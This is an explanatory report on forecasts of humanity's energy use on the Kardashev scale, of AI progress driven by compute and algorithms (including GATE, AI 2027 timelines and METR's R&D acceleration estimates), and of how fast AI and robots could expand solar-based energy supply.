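Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting the progression of human civilization on the Kardashev Scale through 2060*, looked only a few decades ahead. They trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate a country's energy use from its economic output, population, climate and use of biological resources. They then projected those inputs for 40 countries and used a separate statistical model to scale the results up to the whole world.

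The forecast is 887 EJ in 2060, which gives a K of 0.745. Energy use would rise by about 7.4 EJ a year from their 2025 figure, close to the slope of Gurovich's line. They write that reaching Type I may take "millennia" on the present course. If energy use kept growing by 7.4 EJ a year, it would take more than 42,000 years.

The model reproduced past data it had not been trained on almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. But those data came from the same historical period as the training data, so the score is weak evidence of accuracy in 2060. A random forest also has a weakness in forecasting growth, because it averages values from its training data and so cannot predict that a country will use more energy than the highest of them. This may have held down the forecast for the largest consumers, and may partly explain why the result looks like a straight line.

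Other forecasts for the same period are similar. Zhang and colleagues cite the oil company BP's 2022 scenarios, which ranged from about 660 to 760 EJ for 2050, and another study's estimate of 792 EJ for 2060.

They also considered what would happen if practical fusion power arrived around 2060 and had the same effect on energy use as the Second Industrial Revolution. K would then be 0.772 in 2100, compared with 0.753 without fusion. These values correspond to about 1,650 and 1,080 EJ a year. Even with fusion, energy use would grow by only about 1.6% a year after 2060, slower than the average since 1965.

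### Ten futures built from human needs

All these forecasts begin with past energy use or the trends that accompany it. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, instead began by asking what kinds of society might exist in 1,000 years and what their inhabitants would need. They listed 5,760 combinations of political, economic, social and technological conditions, eliminated the inconsistent ones, and grouped the rest into ten scenarios. They used an AI language model to help draft descriptions, which they then checked and revised. For each scenario, they worked out how people would meet needs such as food, protection and leisure, and what technology that would require.

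| Scenario | Main features | K in 1,000 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | Subsistence after high technology declines | 0.60 | None |
| Restoration | Simple technology after a collapse | 0.70 | None |
| Golden Age | Abundance with limited technology | 0.74 | None |
| Big Brother is Watching | Autocracy and scarcity | 0.78 | 0.12% |
| Out of Eden | Earth restored, industry moved into space | 0.78 | None |
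| Ouroboros | Repeated growth and collapse | 0.78 before a collapse | Oscillating |
| Transhumanism | Re-engineered Earth, inhabited Mars | 0.80 | None |
| Wild West | Competition for scarce resources | 0.84 | 0.26% |
| Sword of Damocles | Fragile, fully engineered planets | 0.88 | 0.35% |
| Deus Ex Machina | AI civilisation across the solar system | 1.15 | 0.98% |

Five of the ten scenarios end with stable energy use. Only Deus Ex Machina grows at close to Kardashev's 1% or reaches Type I, and its growth comes from artificial intelligence that has left the Earth to humans. Its power is still about 30,000 times lower than 2.01% growth would produce in the same time. The straight-line projection ends almost exactly at the Wild West's level.

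The scenarios also separate energy use from spread through space, which Kardashev's types combine. In Golden Age, people have small settlements as far out as the outer solar system, yet humanity uses only about a third more energy than today. A companion study with the same main title, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024), compares all ten scenarios and finds that energy use rises much more slowly with a civilisation's spread through space than the Kardashev scale would suggest.

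Haqq-Misra and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios, so the fact that one in ten reaches Type I does not mean there is a 10% chance of it happening. Their energy totals rest on the strong assumption that every person uses 75 gigajoules a year. They reason that rising demand and better efficiency will cancel out. Because today's world average is almost the same, at 73 gigajoules, nearly all the growth in energy use in the scenarios comes from population.

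If everyone used as much energy as Americans did in 2000, the totals would be more than four times higher, but annual growth over 1,000 years would rise by only 0.15 percentage points. The assumption of 75 gigajoules per person matters more if most energy goes to something other than people. The total for Deus Ex Machina uses the same figure for each of 200 trillion inhabitants, although nobody knows how much energy an artificial mind would need.

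### When the causes of growth change

Extrapolation works only while the causes of past growth continue, and they have changed before. By Morris's estimates, energy use per person in the Western core grew by an average of about 0.01% a year between 100 CE and 1800, and by 0.9% a year over the next two centuries. A forecaster in 1800 with perfect records of the previous seventeen centuries would have had no statistical reason to expect the faster growth.

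Even the average since 1800 depends on how one measures it. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) gives world energy use in 1800 as about 6,000 terawatt-hours and average growth in the industrial era as about 2% a year. Growth of 2% a year from that starting point would have multiplied energy use 86-fold by 2025, but the actual increase was about 28-fold, or 1.5% a year.

Population growth, one cause of the recent growth in energy use, is already slowing. Zhang and colleagues report that the world's population rose from 3.68 billion in 1970 to 7.76 billion in 2020. That is 1.5% a year, well over half the rate at which energy use grew. Jiang and Das cite United Nations projections of 10 to 11 billion people in 2100, with growth levelling off. For total energy use to keep growing by 2% a year, energy use per person would therefore have to rise much faster than it has in recent decades.

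Growth in energy use of 2.01% a year is at least conceivable for this century. A population of 10.5 billion would then use about 8,200 watts per person in 2100, less than the American average of 11,000 in 2000. Reaching Type I with the same population would require about 950,000 watts per person, more than 80 times the American figure. People have no obvious use for that much energy, so growth on this scale would need a new source of demand, such as vast numbers of machines, as well as a new supply.

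## How is computing capacity used to forecast AI progress and economic growth?

Forecasts of growth driven by AI usually start from how much computing machines can do, and they get from there to economic output in five steps:

1. Investment and electricity determine how many AI chips companies can run.
2. Chips multiplied by running time give compute, counted in FLOP.
3. Better algorithms make each FLOP go further, which turns compute into effective compute.
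4. Effective compute determines what an AI model can do.
5. Capable models, running in large numbers, take over work and raise output.

Part of the extra output then pays for more chips, so the steps form a loop. Analysts can track chips and electricity fairly well, but they have to infer algorithmic gains from past models, and their estimates of the last two steps are mostly assumptions.

### Money, chips and electricity

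The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the total to rise by another 75% in 2026. Five of these companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production, according to the IEA special report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the AI compute added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, while performance per dollar is growing by 49% a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 implies that spending on chips is growing by about 68% a year, close to the IEA's figure for investment.

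These sales add to a stock of chips that is harder to measure. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so 15 million of them would perform about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, a little above the top of the range Sharma estimated for AI-type work in 2024. The Longterm Wiki figure is undated and probably well out of date, because a stock fed by sales that grow 2.5-fold a year eventually grows at about the same rate, with about 60% of the stock less than a year old.

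The compute used to train the leading language models has grown faster still, fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold). Developers have used more and better chips and trained for longer. Training time has risen 1.4-fold a year, but that growth may soon end. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and on the current trend the leading developers will reach that length around 2027. If training time then stopped rising and nothing made up for it, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year.

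Even 3.6-fold growth is faster than the growth in chip sales, so the leading developers would need an ever larger share of the world's chips. Their share can still rise because others probably control most AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Once such companies hold most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. AI investment is already near $1 trillion a year, so growth in that total could hardly speed up without what Epoch AI calls "dramatic economic changes".

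Electricity use is growing much more slowly than computing. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and the IEA projects that they will use 950 in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Their average power would rise from 55 to 108 billion watts. Data centres built for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and the IEA projects that their use will triple by 2030, growing about 25% a year.

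This projection seems unlikely to hold if the trend in chips continues to 2030. Five years of 2.5-fold growth would multiply computing capacity by almost 100. Three times the electricity would be enough only if operations per joule rose more than 30-fold, doubling every year. In ordinary computers, they have recently doubled every 2.6 years. By Sharma's figures, the newest AI chips are not improving that fast either. Nvidia's R200 of 2026 peaks at 2.5 × 10^13 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, less than the B200 of 2024, although its faster memory should help in real use. So either chip sales will slow down, or data centres will need far more electricity than the IEA expects.

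The IEA thinks a slowdown is more likely. Chipmakers are short of high-bandwidth memory and will probably stay short until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. Some American developers plan to build their own gas plants because grid connections take too long, but only about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. The agency expects more room for growth after 2030, when suppliers will have had time to expand.

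The extra electricity in the 2030 projection would raise humanity's K on the Kardashev scale by only about 0.0003, even counting the fuel burned to generate it.

### From a gigawatt to a training run

The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power use, about as much as a million American homes. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. How large a model could a site like this train in 100 days?

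1. At Sharma's 10^12 FLOP per joule, a site using a gigawatt (10^9 watts) performs 10^21 FLOP/s.
2. A hundred days is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, so the run comes to 8.6 × 10^27 FLOP.
3. Counting chips gives a check. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, 1.5 million H100s have a peak speed of 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.
4. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they averaged 40% of peak speed, the site would perform 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s and the run would come to 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

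The two routes differ by less than a factor of two. Sharma's figure already allows for cooling. (Elsewhere in the paper Sharma divides by a further 1.3 for cooling, which counts it twice.)

Training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run. If training compute grows fivefold a year from that point, the largest run will need about 5 × 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026, which the gigawatt site can supply in 100 days. By the end of 2027, the largest run would need five such sites for 100 days, or two for nine months.

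A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so companies must already have started on most of the sites where they will train AI in 2028. For example, Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Forecasts of physical compute are therefore fairly dependable for a year or two ahead, but much less so after that.

### Effective compute and capability

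A FLOP achieves more today than in 2020 because researchers have found better ways to design and train models. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If today's methods need a quarter of the compute that the reference year's methods needed for the same result, 10^27 physical FLOP count as 4 × 10^27 effective FLOP.

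*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on its economic model of the same name, cites studies in which the compute needed to match a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, the same amount of compute becomes 1.7 to 2.5 times as effective each year. Physical compute also grows fivefold a year, so the effective compute behind the leading models grows roughly 8- to 13-fold a year.

The paper acknowledges that combining all algorithmic progress into one factor is a simplification. Some improvements may help large models much more than small ones, and the measure leaves out the quantity and quality of training data.

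The best support for the next step, from effective compute to capability, comes from scaling laws. These formulas are fitted to past training runs and predict a model's performance from the compute used to train it. They work very well for the measures they were fitted to, such as how accurately a model predicts text, but they don't show what a given score means for a model's ability to do someone's job.

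The capability gained from a given increase in compute can also change. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, whose top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. A forecast based only on the steady growth in training compute would have missed this change.

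Reasoning models use more compute each time they answer, so their gains come partly from running a model for longer. *GATE* treats this as a partial substitute for training:

C = C_T × ι^(1/m)

C_T is the effective compute used in training, ι (iota) is the factor by which running compute increases, and m is between 1 and 2. If m is 2, a model trained on 10^30 FLOP that gets 100 times the usual running compute performs like one trained on 10^31. This trade-off holds only over a few orders of magnitude. A model much too small for a task will fail at it however long it runs.

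### From compute to economic growth

*GATE* borrows its central idea from a model that Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published in 2023. Davidson asked how much effective compute would be needed to train AI that could do every task, and at what lower level AI would begin to have a large effect on the economy. He called the difference between these levels, measured in orders of magnitude, the "FLOP gap". A narrow gap means a sudden transition. For example, if effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude closes in four years.

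In a 2023 discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a reader quoted a summary of Davidson's forecast, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%. The reader suspected that "100%" covered only desk work, because such an AI would not do physical work like finding a leak in an attic.

In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do is

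f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

Here f₀ is the share of tasks already automated, C₀ is the effective compute at which that share starts to rise, and T is the amount needed for full automation. If f₀ is 10% and T is 10,000 times C₀, each tenfold increase in effective compute between C₀ and T automates another 22.5% of tasks. Nobody knows the value of T, or whether progress between the two points would follow a straight line, so users of the model can choose their own values.

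A second equation gives the growth of the total stock of effective compute, which I will write here as E:

dE/dt = E × (dS/dt)/S − δE + I × H × S

S is the efficiency of algorithms, H is the FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware buys, and I is spending on hardware. δE accounts for chips that fail or become obsolete, about 30% of them a year. Better algorithms get more out of every installed chip, whereas hardware improvements apply only to new chips. In further equations, research gets harder as hardware and software near their limits, and chips get more expensive when companies try to buy too many at once.

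The model also caps computing at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, because the Earth can shed only a limited amount of heat. This cap assumes very efficient chips, at 4 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, running on 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A civilisation using that much power would have a K of 0.92.

An imaginary planner divides the compute between training, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and running models, which supplies "digital workers" for the tasks it can already do. The planner also decides how much to invest, aiming to maximise the value of people's consumption over time.

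In Epoch AI's *GATE* model, announced in 2025, economic growth during automation reaches 6% to 60% a year, or 2 to 20 times its recent average of 3%. Even with cautious assumptions about research, the model predicts that within two decades the world will have enough effective compute to automate most tasks. Investment in compute in the model can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time of the announcement.

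That last result fits the real world badly. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the model's ideal investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 60 times what the largest technology companies spent. Its default settings also give growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. If investors are uncertain and capture only part of the benefit of research, the model's initial investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho cannot identify the reason for the remaining gap, but they suspect both that the world invests too little and that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see.

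One likely fault is that GATE does not model robots and instead lets software replace people at any task, including physical work. Epoch AI recommends reading the results as a qualitative picture of how the loop behaves, and the investment figures support that advice.

### Forecasts from the history of output

Models that leave out computers also produce growth rates like these. In *Long-Term Growth As a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years. He found three periods of roughly steady growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting period and every 909 years in the farming period, and it doubles every 6.3 years in the industrial period. If another transition brought a similar speed-up, the economy would double about every two weeks.

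Hanson assumes only that the next transition would resemble the last two, so his forecast doesn't depend on a theory of what would cause it. Two cases are very few to generalise from, and output figures for the distant past are even rougher than Morris's energy estimates.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) replaces the separate periods with a single rule: the larger the economy, the faster it grows. If the growth rate g rises in proportion to output raised to some power B, output becomes infinite after 1/(Bg) years. With g at 3% and B at 0.5, that takes 67 years. Roodman added random shocks to the model and fitted it to output since 10,000 BCE. The median date at which output became infinite was 2047. He took this as a sign that growth of this kind is unstable and that something outside the model must interrupt it, not as a literal forecast.

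The usual explanation for the rule is that a richer world feeds more people, who have more ideas, which make the world richer. In the twentieth century richer families began to have fewer children, and world growth has slowed since the 1960s. AI could restore the link between output and the number of workers, because a growing economy can build more digital workers much as it builds more machines. Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, says this is how the model can produce an acceleration. Potlogea and Ho find the same mechanism behind explosive growth in a range of standard economic models. The historical models and GATE are therefore not really independent support for one another, because both depend on more output leading to more workers. For the future, that requires AI to be a good substitute for people.

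### Tasks that hold back the rest

Many economists doubt that AI will be good enough. Potlogea and Ho cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years. A common objection, which builds on the economist William Baumol's work in the 1960s, is that most production needs many different tasks, and a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. A hospital with free and instant diagnosis still needs nurses. As automated tasks become cheap, the tasks that only people can do make up more of the cost and limit total output.

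GATE includes this effect through a parameter, ρ, that sets how easily one task can replace another. The default value of −0.65 makes replacement difficult, so the standard formula for combining tasks limits what automation can achieve. Suppose AI does a share f of tasks without limit and at no cost, while people do the rest. The economy's total labour input can rise at most by a factor of (1 − f)^(−2.54) if displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, or (1 − f)^(−1.54) if none of them do.

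| Share of tasks automated | Most that labour input can rise, if workers move | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |

The objection is therefore correct about the level of output. With half of all tasks automated, no number of data centres could raise labour input more than sixfold. Growth, however, depends on how quickly the economy reaches its limit and how quickly that limit rises. A 2.5-fold increase over five years is growth of 20% a year.

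Potlogea and Ho find that economic growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30%, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI can do 50–70% of them. They then add three assumptions that slow growth. Companies invest too little in research because others share the benefits, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers never find other tasks. With these assumptions, growth at 40% automation is 12% a year, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

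The reply shows that bottlenecks alone need not prevent very fast growth, but not that the share of automated tasks will rise quickly, because in GATE that share follows from effective compute by assumption. As Potlogea and Ho point out, the share also counts tasks that AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it for them.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan focus on that difference in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will come at the pace of human and organisational change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, a forecast could correctly predict every step from chips to capability and still predict the rise in economic output far too early.

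The IEA expects much smaller effects than GATE projects. It estimates that growth from AI would raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1–4% over what it would otherwise be. The estimate is low partly because the IEA expects most of the growth to come in services and in rich countries, where extra output needs relatively little extra energy.

### Forecasts from the speed of AI research

A forecaster can avoid most of these economic questions by predicting only when AI will be able to do AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development within about two years. The group's model places milestones on a common scale by estimating how much effective compute each one requires. One milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than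 stop using AI to write code.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, set that requirement in three ways: from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, from AI companies' revenue, and from how much AI speeds up their engineers. They prefer the last. A simple version of it assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2 in August 2026 and at 20 for an automated coder, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

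The starting value is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at about 4, while METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured only 1.04 to 1.2 in an experiment and thought that result was too low. Starting from 4 brings the date forward to September 2027, and starting from 1.2 delays it to May 2029.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, uses unpublished company data to estimate whether AI is speeding up research there. The 11-week investigation, summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), also included staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training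 compute was not the cause. The gain therefore came largely from the third step, better algorithms and methods, which figures for chips and electricity would not have shown.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of that by November 2026 had been less than 4%. They also forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

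| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up per point on a capability index | July to December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

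All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably come in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at almost all tasks before 2028.

The methods agree quite closely, but they share much of their evidence, most of which comes from one company. METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. If 1.4 is right and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up due to AI is only about 1.3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

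AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the original scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%.

They also expected growth in training compute to slow, which matters even if AI takes over the research. A better algorithm improves an AI model only after someone uses it in training, which takes chips and time. When Lifland and colleagues added this delay to their forecasting model in August, the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff fell.

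## How fast could AI and robots expand the energy supply?

A better algorithm can spread through existing data centres in months, but a larger energy supply needs new mines, factories and power plants. People build these today, so the supply of workers limits how fast they can be built. If AI and robots could do all the work, machines could build more machines, and growth would depend on how quickly they did so. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this an "industrial explosion" in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automating research.

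### From directed workers to self-copying factories

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master office work before physical work, because office work leaves plentiful records to learn from and needs no robots. In their first stage, AI therefore directs human workers. The workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that AI could watch what they did and advise them. The note multiplies three gains in physical output:

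- Workers become about twice as productive, because the best in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Firms become about three times as productive, which is roughly the lead that top firms have now.
- The manual workforce doubles as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over.

The product is 12, which they round to 10, but that is probably too high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses American data in which a plant near the top of its industry gets only about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes about a third of the spread between plants to things AI could improve, such as management. Twice as many workers would also need more machines and materials.

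In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and factories run by AI make more robots and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that the number of robots would at first double in about a year:

1. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their physical capital. If all of that value were new capital, the stock would double in two years. Better control by AI might cut this to a year or less.
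2. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people earning $40,000 a year pays for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly, instead of renting space in old ones, raises the estimate to between one and two years. Savings on human planning and design bring it back to about one.

Both methods use prices as a proxy for physical capacity. An appendix to the note arrives at "a few years" instead of one year. The most recent doubling in the number of robots worldwide took six years.

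Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take half a year each and the three after that a quarter of a year each, so any number of doublings would fit within six years. Something must therefore interrupt the process, as with economic models in which output becomes infinite.

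The note gives two possible sources for that limit. One is the Earth's capacity. If robots were as efficient as human bodies, at 100 watts each, 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 10^14 of them. They would use 10^16 watts, which is Type I. That many robots would be a billion times today's number of humanoid robots, and by then the most optimistic learning curve would put the doubling time at less than a second. No factory could work that fast, so the curve must stop holding before that point.

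The other limit comes from biology. In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines build things from the bottom up, and small things can usually copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the fastest plausible doubling time is days or weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that flies prove physical things can double that fast, but calls the analogy weak evidence about AI. Flies find their food ready-made, while machines need materials that must first be processed, such as aluminium.

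### Why energy payback time limits growth

The energy needed to build an energy system gives a firmer limit. Suppose that a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day. Its energy payback time, T, is 10 days. If all its output goes into making more panels, each panel supplies the energy for a tenth of a new one every day. For N panels,

dN/dt = N/T.

The number of panels therefore grows at a rate of 1/T, or 10% a day, and doubles in T × ln 2, or 6.9 days. The doubling time is shorter than T because new panels start helping to make others straight away.

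An economy that runs on these panels cannot keep increasing its energy use faster than this, even if labour, materials and factories cost nothing. A short payback time makes fast growth possible but doesn't guarantee it, because something else may be scarcer than energy.

### What today's technology allows

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) extends this reasoning from panels to a whole economy. He uses American input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other, together with data on the buildings and machines each one needs. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

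*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), which opens Binder's series, models an economy in which machines replace every worker. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, at tasks worth $30 an hour, produces about $260,000 of value a year and pays for itself in six weeks. An AI server with eight chips replaces more than a hundred workers, if Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain. Even if both robots and computing cost ten times as much, output could double in just over two years. Binder gets a doubling time of 1.2 years after allowing for construction delays and poorer ores, and assuming that factories run as they would in a national emergency. If people consume part of the output, the doubling time rises to about 2.2 years in his example.

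He later excluded offices and other capital that exist only for human workers, and calculated each industry's payback time. This is how long an industry's capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, leaving out the cost of other industries' capital.

| Industry | Payback time with current technology | With an electrified economy run on solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
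| Electricity generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth of the whole economy** | **1.15 a year** | **0.48 a year** |

Output doubles every seven months at a continuous growth rate of 1.15 a year, and every 17 months at 0.48. The second rate is lower because today's solar plants take so much energy to build. Fossil fuels allow faster growth, but Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, and burning coal and gas on that scale would do vast damage to the climate.

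Energy is the tightest limit in these results, but only by a small margin. If energy were free, the maximum growth rate would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months. The industries that make machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth.

In Part 3, Binder estimates that better use of existing or historical methods could raise the maximum to between 1 and 2 a year. Some of the gain comes from returning to old methods that used many workers and little machinery, which make sense when robot labour is cheap. More comes from building things that wear out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, output would grow a billionfold over the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so what the machine produced in its later years would hardly matter.

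### A solar system made to last one year

Most of a silicon solar panel's mass protects it outdoors for decades, which is why the panel takes about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make. Binder used the AI model Claude to help design a system that has to last only one year.

The panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers spread over soil. A machine would roll it out and staple it to the ground. It contains two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that works in very thin films. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre of panel weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. At a sunny site it would supply 40 watts, averaged over day and night, so it would take 1.2 days to produce the energy used to make the panel alone.

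Most users need power in other places and at other times of day, so the full design adds cables, voltage converters, a 1,000-kilometre transmission line and iron-air batteries. These batteries turn iron ore into metal as they charge and let the metal rust as they discharge. They lose about 45% of the energy put into them, but their main ingredient is almost free.

| Part of the system | Energy to build, in megajoules per watt delivered | Days of output to pay it back |
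|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and transmission | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| Storage | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

Building the long-distance line takes far more energy than building the equipment that collects the power. With storage but no line, the payback time would be 4.3 days. With a 3,000-kilometre line, it would be 28 days. These figures assume today's methods of making materials. If each material were made with the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the payback time for the 1,000-kilometre system would be 3.4 days.

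Replacing everything once a year would take only about 3% of the system's output. The main drawback of the short life would be the extra material and work, since robots would have to collect and recycle the old film.

### Adding the factories and the delays

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double about every week if building factories took no energy. But factories take energy to build too, and that energy matters much more when growth is fast.

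A pot for smelting aluminium takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the aluminium it makes in a year takes about 62 terajoules. After 16 days, as much energy has gone into the aluminium as into the pot. Over decades of use, the pot's share of the energy would be negligible. But if the economy grows at a rate λ, the average age of its machines is only 1/λ. At 5% a day that is 20 days, and building the pot adds 80% to the energy needed to make the aluminium.

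Binder estimated this effect for 36 processes, from refining copper to putting up transmission towers. Together they add 154λ days to the payback time, where λ is the growth rate per day. The fastest possible growth therefore satisfies

λ × (10.4 + 154λ) = 1.

The solution is 0.054 a day, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. If users took half the power and the system reinvested the rest, the right-hand side would be 0.5 and the doubling time would rise to 21 days.

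Delays slow growth further, because energy spent building a factory yields nothing until the factory is finished. Refining copper takes about a week, most of the plants take two or three weeks to build, and a solar field finished at sunset generates no power until morning. With these delays included, the doubling time is about 16 days.

Claude also did much of the work of sizing the factories, most of which are lighter than today's equivalents. To test the effect of this, Binder repeated the calculation with the amount of capital that industry uses now, and the doubling time before delays rose from 13 days to 32. Doubling would therefore still be fast without unusually light factories, provided the solar power system works as designed.

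### Materials and land

The system would also need a lot of metal. The table shows how many millions of tonnes it would need at three levels of power. A terawatt (TW) is 10^12 watts and a petawatt (PW) is 10^15. Reserves are deposits that miners could profitably extract now, and resources also include known deposits they might extract later.

| Element | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Resources |
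|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | under 0.19 | no figure |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | over 90,000 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | no figure |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | over 350 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | over 260,000 |

At 100 TW, about five times humanity's present power, the system would need more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder expects that designers could do without caesium. At 1 PW, demand for tin and nickel would also exceed reserves.

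He writes that copper would become a constraint only once panels covered most of the land. By his own table, it would happen much sooner, because a system of about 1.7 PW would use up the listed copper resources. The claim fits better with the estimate in Part 1 of 5 to 6 billion tonnes, which includes undiscovered deposits. Aluminium could also replace copper in most electrical equipment, though the equipment would be somewhat larger. Scarce metals would force several redesigns, but they don't seem to rule out growth to many times today's power.

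Land area sets a clearer limit on solar power. Binder's highest level, 6 PW, is what solar panels would produce if they covered all the land on Earth, including farms, cities and Antarctica, and every square metre were as productive as a sunny site. That is 60% of the power of a Type I civilisation, or a K of 0.98.

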